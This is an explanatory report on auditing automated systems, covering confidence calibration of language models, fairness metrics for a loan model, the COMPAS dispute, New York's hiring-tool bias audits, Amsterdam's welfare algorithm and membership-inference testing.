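Stated confidence is easy to collect but often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small instruction-trained models report almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103.

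Five of the models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the result for someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. They weren't necessarily all badly calibrated, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24. Only a score above 0.25 proves miscalibration, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

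The evidence on agreement is mixed. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analysed 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Of the four methods it compared on these answers, only agreement was well calibrated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found much worse results on difficult science questions. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

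Müller and colleagues had models reason at length and judge each multiple-choice option separately, while Ding asked GPT-4.1 to answer without step-by-step reasoning. For a smaller model in Ding's study, reasoning reduced the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Agreement between different models isn't a safe substitute either, because Ding found that GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

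Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions, and the differences were too small to show which was best. Agreement is a sensible starting point for the lender if it can run each payslip several times, but only a test on the lender's own documents can show how often answers with 80% agreement are correct.

Confidence scores can also have a low ECE without helping reviewers decide which figures to check. If the assistant gets 90% of figures right and always reports 90% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't distinguish correct figures from incorrect ones. The auditor should therefore also report the AUROC of the confidence scores, with correct answers as the positive cases.

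### What counts as correct in a long answer

If three of the four claims in a payslip summary are right, whether the summary counts as correct depends on the grading rule. Müller and colleagues graded only the final answer to each question, so a response with faulty reasoning could still count as correct. That suits an exam question but not a summary, where every figure matters.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models tasks with one exact solution, such as multiplying matrices, so they could mark every number and every row without a judge. Confidence scores were much better at separating right rows from wrong ones than at separating right numbers from wrong ones. Token-based scores did better than stated confidence, probably in part because the researchers rescaled the scores first.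 Models that reasoned step by step were more accurate, which explained their lower expected calibration error (ECE), but their confidence was worse at separating right from wrong.

Ordinary text has no exact solution, so *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits answers into short claims and gives each its own confidence, which helps a reviewer see which claim to check. On trivia questions, the method had an ECE of 0.006 with GPT-4o, but with each of the other four models tested, at least one simpler method had a lower ECE. On questions built around common misconceptions, the ECE with GPT-4o rose to 0.412 because the model was confident in false claims.

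Someone also has to judge whether each claim is true, and their mistakes distort the result. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the judge mislabels 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the assistant seems overconfident by 8 percentage points. Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that more data doesn't generally remove this kind of bias.

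If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, they can correct for them: (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90. This correction assumes the judge makes mistakes equally often at every confidence level, which may be false if confident-sounding claims are more persuasive. For payslips, the auditor can mostly avoid the problem by having staff check each figure in a few hundred documents against payroll records.

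## Choosing and calculating fairness metrics

The loan model sends group B's borrowers to manual review far more often than group A's. Whether this is unfair depends on which borrowers the auditor compares. A fairness metric applies a measure such as the false-positive rate to each group separately and compares the results. The counts for the audited month are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
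| Flagged, defaulted | 310 | 130 |
| Flagged, repaid | 1,090 | 470 |
| Passed, defaulted | 410 | 150 |
| Passed, repaid | 6,190 | 1,250 |
| Total loans | 8,000 | 2,000 |

### What each metric compares

| Metric | Complaint it answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection-rate parity: equal shares flagged | "You review people like us more often" | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| Equal false-positive rates | "I was going to repay, and you held me up" | 15.0% | 27.3% |
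| Equal true-positive rates | "You gave more of us loans we couldn't repay" | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Equal precision | "A flag is weaker evidence against us" | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| Calibration within groups: predicted and actual default rates | "Our scores overstate our risk" | 9.7%, 9.0% | 11.7%, 14.0% |

Selection-rate parity serves the group as a whole. Calculating it doesn't require outcome data, so the auditor can check it on last month's loans. But it doesn't account for risk, so the lender could achieve it without helping anyone, by flagging another 1,000 group A borrowers at random.

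Equal false-positive rates would benefit reliable borrowers in group B, because at group A's rate about 210 fewer of them would face a needless review each month. Borrowers who will default benefit from equal true-positive rates, provided that a review protects them from a loan they can't afford. The gap in true-positive rates is 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, so it could be chance. A model satisfies equalised odds if both rates are equal across groups.

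Equal precision serves flagged borrowers and the reviewers, who need a flag to imply the same default risk in every group. Calibration matters most when the lender uses scores to set prices. If each default costs $5,000, those prices would overcharge group A's borrowers by an average of $35 and undercharge group B's by $115. Group A therefore has reason to complain about prices, even though the same model gives group B reason to complain about reviews.

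*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines calibration more loosely than most researchers do. It requires only that a given score correspond to the same risk in both groups, so a model that reported double everyone's actual risk would satisfy it. Chouldechova also points out that a calibrated model can have unequal precision, because precision averages over all the scores above the threshold and one group may have more of the very high ones.

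Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, whatever their group. It addresses complaints like that of a borrower whose application was reviewed when a colleague with the same salary and debts was not. The auditor defines a distance between applications and checks that close pairs get close scores. The check has to use scores rather than decisions, because any threshold separates some nearly identical people. The distance is difficult to choose. If it includes postcode, two people with the same finances in different neighbourhoods count as dissimilar, and the metric misses a gap it should detect.

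Counterfactual fairness requires that a borrower's score would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group. The loan model doesn't use the group label, so changing the label is not enough to test this. Group membership may still have affected the model's inputs, such as income. If employers pay group B 10% less for the same work, the auditor could raise group B incomes to remove that gap and rescore the applications. Perhaps 90 of the 600 flagged borrowers would then pass. That number depends on the assumed 10% gap, which the lender's data can't confirm.

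### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit comes from American employment law. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Selection means a favourable outcome such as a job offer, so the lender's equivalent is passing without a review. The model passes 70% of group B and 82.5% of group A, a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the rule.

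The same model flags group B 1.7 times as often as group A. The rule is easy to satisfy when the unfavourable outcome is rare. For example, if a lender flagged 2% of one group and 10% of another, the ratio of their pass rates would still be 0.92.

Even under the EEOC's guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out adverse impact. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The lender's gap of 12.5 points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain it. The EEOC also looks first at the whole selection process and usually leaves the separate steps alone if the final result shows no adverse impact. Because the lender's reviewers grant nearly every loan, an audit that followed this approach could overlook the reviews.

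### Why the metrics conflict

The false-positive rate follows from three other numbers. In a group of *N* borrowers with default rate *p*, the model correctly flags *pN* × TPR defaulters, where TPR is the true-positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, or about 3.5 at a precision of 22%. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* borrowers who repay gives the false-positive rate (FPR):

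FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

| | Odds of default | Wrong flags per correct flag | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 0.099 | 3.52 | 0.431 | 0.150 |
| Group B | 0.163 | 3.62 | 0.464 | 0.273 |
| B divided by A | 1.65 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.83 |

Most of the gap comes from the difference in default rates. Even with group A's precision and true-positive rate, group B would have a false-positive rate of 24.6%.

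Chouldechova uses this equation to prove that an imperfect model with equal precision can't also have equal false-positive and true-positive rates if the groups' default rates differ. She describes three ways to choose which equality to give up. If group A's results stayed the same, group B's would be:

| What the lender equalises | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision and FPR | 26% | 15% | 22% |
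| Precision and TPR | 43% | 25% | 22% |
| TPR and FPR | 43% | 15% | 32% |

Group B's defaulters would lose protection under the first option, and its reliable borrowers would still face more reviews under the second. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases. Raising group B's threshold would not be enough for this lender to achieve it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering group B's false-positive rate to 15% would also lower its true-positive rate to about 30%. The lender would need a model that better separates group B's defaulters from its reliable borrowers.

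*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, without any threshold. A model can be calibrated within each group, give defaulters the same average score in both groups, and give borrowers who repay the same average score in both groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal default rates.

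The reason takes one equation. If *x* is the average score of borrowers who repay and *y* is the average score of defaulters, a calibrated group's overall average must equal its default rate, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Unless prediction is perfect, this rearranges to:

*x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If a calibrated but imperfect loan model gives borrowers who repay the same average score in two groups, and does the same for borrowers who default, the groups must have the same default rate. For example, suppose 9% of group A and 14% of group B default, and borrowers who repay have an average score of 8% in each group. Defaulters must then average 19% in group A and 51% in group B.

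Kleinberg and colleagues show that a model can even come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the default rates are close to equal. The result also applies to risk estimates made by people, so replacing the model with human judgement wouldn't remove the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had at least two years of follow-up. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or above as a prediction of reoffending.

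| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recorded as reoffending | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders missed | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica argued that people who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a higher-risk label if they were Black. Age and criminal record didn't fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

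The tool's developer, Northpointe, answered that precision was about equal across races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS as calibrated. On this view, a score of 7 should mean the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Otherwise, judges would have a reason to treat defendants with equal scores differently.

Because Black and white defendants reoffended at different rates, equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable, but it didn't determine the size of the gap in false positives. If the predictions for Black defendants had had the same precision and true-positive rate as those for white defendants, their false-positive rate would have been 38% instead of 45%. Lowering it to the white rate at the same precision would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

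Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The precision figures above are therefore probably too high. The error rates hardly change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Both sides' numbers were broadly right. Northpointe's answer is good evidence that a high score meant roughly the same risk for both groups, but it doesn't address the complaint of a defendant who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and others the minimum. If the two penalties were ten months apart, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants who didn't.

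### Choosing a metric

The auditor first determines whether the decision that follows a flag burdens or benefits the person flagged. A COMPAS flag can lead to detention, so the false-positive rate matters most to people who wouldn't reoffend. In the health-cost case, a flag led to extra care, so the algorithm harmed the sick patients it missed. To measure that harm, the auditor compares true-positive rates across groups, using actual illness as the outcome.

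The auditor then works out whom each type of error harms. At the lender, a wrong flag delays a reliable borrower, so the false-positive rate is relevant. The true-positive rate is also relevant because a missed defaulter may end up with unaffordable debt. If the lender also uses the scores to set prices, they need to be calibrated within groups.

The law may require other comparisons, and American law changed considerably in 2026. The main issue is disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy harms one group disproportionately without a legitimate business reason. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) page on its credit rules, the bureau removed its "effects test" in April and declared that federal credit law doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives 21 July as the effective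 date. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims.

An American lender still has reason to compare groups. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued to challenge the credit rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States are also acting independently. California's legislature has passed a bill to step up enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, although the industry is asking a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

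The four-fifths rule may soon disappear. In June 2026, the Justice Department called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House. The law firm Ogletree points out that the underlying employment statute remains in force and that private plaintiffs and states can still use it. The National Law Review notes that statistics can also help prove intentional discrimination. An American lender should therefore still calculate selection rates, even if it bases its main claim on something else.

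Finally, the lender and the auditor agree on one main metric in advance, because otherwise the lender could pick precision, which it passes. Suppose their acceptance criterion is a difference of at most 5 points between the two false-positive rates. The gap is 12.4 points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 14.6, so the claim fails.

The auditor should also use the equation to check whether the criteria are compatible. If the lender also insisted on equal precision, group B's false-positive rate could be at most 20%, and its true-positive rate could then be at most 35%, compared with 43% for group A. The lender has to decide whether to accept that difference. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a definition, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The people accountable for lending policy should therefore make the choice, after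 hearing from borrowers in both groups.

### Small and overlapping groups

Suppose 200 of group B's loans went to people under 25, and 28 of them defaulted. A true-positive rate of 44%, calculated from those 28, would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the real rate could be anywhere from 26% to 62%. A false-positive rate of 27% would be more precise, with a margin of about 7 points, because it is calculated from the 172 borrowers who repaid. An auditor may therefore have enough data to test one fairness claim about a small group but not another.

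Combining attributes quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, which leaves an average of only 25 defaulters in each. The auditor can't skip the combinations, because gaps can cancel in the totals. Imagine four equally large groups of reliable borrowers:

| False-positive rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethnic group 1 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
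| Ethnic group 2 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Both | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Separate checks by sex and by ethnicity would both show perfect equality, even though the model wrongly flags some groups twice as often as others.

The most reliable remedy is to combine several months of loans, which the EEOC's guidelines allow when numbers are small. Ten months like the audited one would contain about 280 defaulters under 25 in group B and reduce the margin of error to 6 percentage points. A statistical model can also reduce the effect of chance by pulling each small group's estimate towards the average. However, this can hide a group that the system treats badly, so the auditor should show the raw counts as well.

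### When nobody recorded the group

Lenders often don't know their borrowers' ethnicity, and American credit rules limit what they may collect. Leaving the attribute out of the model doesn't remove disparities, as the child-welfare audit found, and without data on it the auditor can't compare groups. Where the law permits, the auditor can survey a sample of borrowers about their ethnicity, keeping answers voluntary and hidden from the people who make lending decisions. But the borrowers who answer may differ from those who don't.

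The alternative is a proxy, such as a guess from surname and address. Suppose a proxy identifies 80% of group B correctly and wrongly places 5% of group A in group B. If its mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged, the measured false-positive rates will be 24.7% and 15.6%, and the gap will shrink from 12.4 points to 9.2.

The auditor can correct for this by checking the proxy against borrowers who have stated their group. Among reliable borrowers, about 79% of those labelled B belong to group B, and so do about 5% of those labelled A. The measured gap is therefore about 74% of the true one, and dividing 9.2 by 0.74 gives 12.4 again.

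The correction fails if the proxy's mistakes are correlated with the model's flags. For example, a proxy based on address may miss group B borrowers in wealthy areas, whom the model rarely flags. If the model wrongly flagged only 10% of the reliable borrowers the proxy missed, the measured gap would be 13.5 points, larger than the true one. The auditor therefore needs to compare flag rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled people in the checked sample, as well as count the proxy's mistakes.

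### When the labels are biased

All the metrics that use outcomes require the outcomes to mean the same thing in each group. The COMPAS data recorded arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, its recorded reoffending rate will be too high relative to the other's. Some apparent false positives in the other group will be people who did reoffend but weren't caught.

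Biased labels can make an unfair model look fair. Suppose the lender's staff let 280 group A borrowers postpone payments they had missed and recorded no default, but recorded the same behaviour in group B as default. If the model had flagged 120 of those 280 borrowers, group A's true precision would be 430/1,400, or 31%, compared with 22% for group B. A flag would then be weaker evidence of default for group B's borrowers than for group A's, although the recorded precision is almost equal.

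To detect this, the auditor has to apply one definition to everyone's payment records, such as a payment more than 90 days late. If no better record exists, as with undetected crime, the auditor can calculate how much the groups' recording errors would have to differ to reverse the finding. Selection rates are calculated without the labels, so they deserve more weight when the labels are doubtful, even though they can't show whether a difference in risk justifies a gap between groups.

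## What fairness audits of real systems have missed

Selection rates are easy to write into law because they can be calculated without outcome data. New York City included them in Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

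### New York's bias audits

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects applicants of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the rate is the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate, the same comparison used in the four-fifths rule. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

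The calculation also doesn't account for whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. This kind of audit would give the loan model a ratio of 0.85 and miss the 12.4-point gap in false-positive rates between groups of reliable borrowers.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if they rely on its output alone, give that output more weight than anything else, or use it to overrule human judgement. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found just 13 different audit reports. They chose the title because a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer may have decided that its tool isn't covered.

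By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. The audits revealed some disparities but could easily have missed others.

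One reason is that about 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough data from real hiring. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour a group only by chance, so a tool was very unlikely to fail that test, no matter how it treated real people.

Another reason is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the lender had made another 500 loans to people who hadn't stated their group. An auditor who left them out would still report a ratio of 0.85. If all 500 belonged to group B and the model had flagged every one, group B's pass rate would fall from 70% to 56% (1,400/2,500), and the ratio would be 0.68. If it had flagged none of them, the ratio would be 0.92.

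Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it puts all the unknown applicants in one group. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. An auditor who reported these limits beside each ratio would at least show which results depend on the missing data.

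The city rarely noticed defects in the audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DCWP had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

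Enforcement may now become stricter. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and employers can be fined up to $1,500 a day for each violation. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more audits, but it wouldn't change what they measure.

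### Gaps that disappear when jobs are pooled

New York lets auditors combine data from several employers and many kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can hide. Its data came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers, and covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

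Applicants to these positions played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The others had little chance of reaching a human recruiter, because the average position drew about 2,400 applications.

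Across all positions combined, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8, which agreed with earlier research by pymetrics. But American guidelines call for assessing each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

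| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Impact ratio across all positions | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although Dunham (2026) describes them as shares of applicants in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them.

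Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the effect to Dunham with a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Recommended | White applicants | Black applicants | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse | 400 of 800 (50%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 1.10 |
| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
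| Both jobs | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 1.00 |

The 40 extra recommendations for warehouse work cancel out the 40 missing ones in finance. An auditor who pooled the jobs would therefore report perfect equality, even though the system recommends Black applicants less often for the finance job.

In the real data, pooling probably hid the problem mainly by mixing positions that had large gaps with many more that had small ones. The gaps didn't cancel completely, since the overall ratio for Black applicants was still only 0.84, and adverse impact against white applicants was rare, at 4 of 877 positions. Even pooling similar jobs can hide adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 8 of 48 positions had adverse impact against them.

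Checks during development didn't prevent these gaps either. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. In a study the company funded, outside researchers found that it had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact during training. One possible explanation is that job applicants differed from the employees and database profiles in the training data. An auditor can find out only by testing each model on actual applicants.

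Testing each position separately leaves less data for each test. With 50 Black applicants and a selection rate of 50%, the margin of error for that rate is about 14 percentage points. An employer with few applicants should therefore combine several rounds of hiring for the same job before combining different jobs.

Even a perfect audit of one employer will miss some harms. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions had been independent. Detecting this pattern requires following applicants across employers.

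About 60% of applicants in the study hadn't stated their race, and all the data predate the enforcement of New York's law. The researchers also couldn't measure how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Adverse impact alone doesn't make an employer's conduct illegal. Still, Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own example of the calculation appears to merge all positions and employers, so an auditor who followed it could miss the same gaps.

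### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder than most cities to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation, which staff had previously decided by hand. The city wrote in the Dutch register of algorithms that it chose to run a pilot because the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process did and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

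Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which stated sex or ethnic background. The city had trained it on investigators' past cases, so it could have learned their prejudices. The labels also depended on the investigators' subjective judgement.

The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but the direction and size of the gap depended on the measure:

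| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row. It reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm, and that groups should bear this burden equally. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

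Two groups can score the same on this measure even if their members who needed no investigation were flagged at different rates. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch figure, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

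Before the pilot, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as Western nationals. The city then reweighted the training records. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion.

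The correction removed most of the gap by nationality on the measure the city had chosen. But the city hadn't tried to correct any other gap, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

The corrected model screened all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the project in November.

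Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but staff had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months and Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the gaps.

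The city could have found these problems without exposing anyone to them. Lighthouse Reports describes no trial of the corrected model on new applications before it went live, although the original model had one. The city let the model replace the manual process entirely, so it couldn't compare the two during the pilot. If staff had continued to screen a random sample of applications, the city would have known whether they treated women and Dutch applicants better than the model did.

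Lighthouse Reports criticises the city for concentrating on one definition of fairness and one kind of group. Ragnedda and Ruiu object to such projects more broadly, because even a statistically balanced system can serve a punitive welfare policy. An audit may record lower administrative costs but miss the time applicants spend on investigations, paperwork and appeals. The city's best answer is that the manual process was biased too. It wrongly investigated women more often than men, for example, so abandoning the model didn't make the treatment of applicants fair.

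### What disclosure has changed

Danaé Metaxa, who worked on *Auditing the Audits*, still defends the method. Scheffler (2026) reports in *Opening AI's black box* that Metaxa values audits because they let outsiders learn how a system behaves and what harm it does without seeing inside it.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps. Because New York's employers had to publish their audits, the Comptroller's staff could recheck them, and DCWP promised to improve. There is much less evidence that hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report at the same web address, and many reports didn't identify the version of the tool. Even when an impact ratio had risen, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had improved or the auditor had used different data.

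The hiring study was possible only because pymetrics volunteered its data and gave up any right to veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

Amsterdam is the clearest case of a measurement changing a decision, because the city ended the project over the pilot's results. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also released its code and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The journalists had to trust the totals it sent back, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could no longer recreate the split between training and test data.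 The lender can keep its results reproducible by saving the exact data, code and model version behind every figure in its audit.

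## Testing whether the model reveals its training data

The loan model's outputs may also reveal facts about past borrowers. This is a separate problem from the leakage that inflated the model's test results. Auditors usually measure this exposure with membership inference, in which they take a person's record and try to work out from the model's outputs whether the record was in the training data.

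An attacker would already need to know a person's income, debts and outcome to attack the loan model this way, and would learn only that the person was a past borrower, so the harm may be small. The harm would be greater if the lender had trained the model only on people in debt counselling. The test is useful even when revealing membership is harmless, because its result also gives an upper limit on how well other attacks on the training data can do, as Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*.

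### Why training records stand out

Training fits a model to its records, so the model usually gives a record's actual outcome a higher probability than it would have if that record had been left out. For example, if a leaf of a decision tree (the end of one chain of questions) contains four borrowers, one of whom defaulted, it predicts a 25% risk of default. Adding a fifth borrower who also defaulted raises the prediction to 40%. One more default would hardly change the prediction in a leaf with 400 borrowers, so unusual people, who share a leaf with few others, are the most exposed.

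The simplest attack flags a record as training data if the model confidently predicted its actual outcome. But some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, such as that of a well-paid borrower with no debts who repaid. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this attack on an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), using equal numbers of members (images from the training data) and non-members. Of the 1% of images that the model fitted best, only 48% were members, so the attack did slightly worse than guessing.

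### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, accounts for how easy each record is to predict by estimating what the same kind of model would predict for that record with and without having trained on it.

The auditor first needs non-members that resemble the members. The developers' random split provides them because its held-out loans come from the same months as the training loans, although it was a poor way to measure performance. The auditor removes borrowers with loans in both sets, pools the remaining loans, and trains 256 comparison models with the lender's own code, each on a random half of the pool. Each loan is then in the training data of about 128 models and absent from the rest.

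For each loan, the auditor records the probability *p* that each comparison model gives to the actual outcome. The auditor converts it to log-odds, as in the calibration check, because these roughly follow a bell curve. For one borrower who defaulted, the results might be:

| Comparison models | Typical predicted risk | Average log-odds | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained without this borrower | 25% | −1.10 | 0.3 |
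| Trained with this borrower | 40% | −0.41 | 0.2 |

The lender's model predicts a risk of 38%, or log-odds of −0.49. The auditor calculates how likely this value is under each bell curve and divides:

Λ = *p*(−0.49 | trained with) / *p*(−0.49 | trained without) ≈ 11

The prediction is about 11 times as likely if the borrower was in the training data. The auditor flags the borrower as a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold set high enough that few non-members exceed it. On a standard image dataset, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack.

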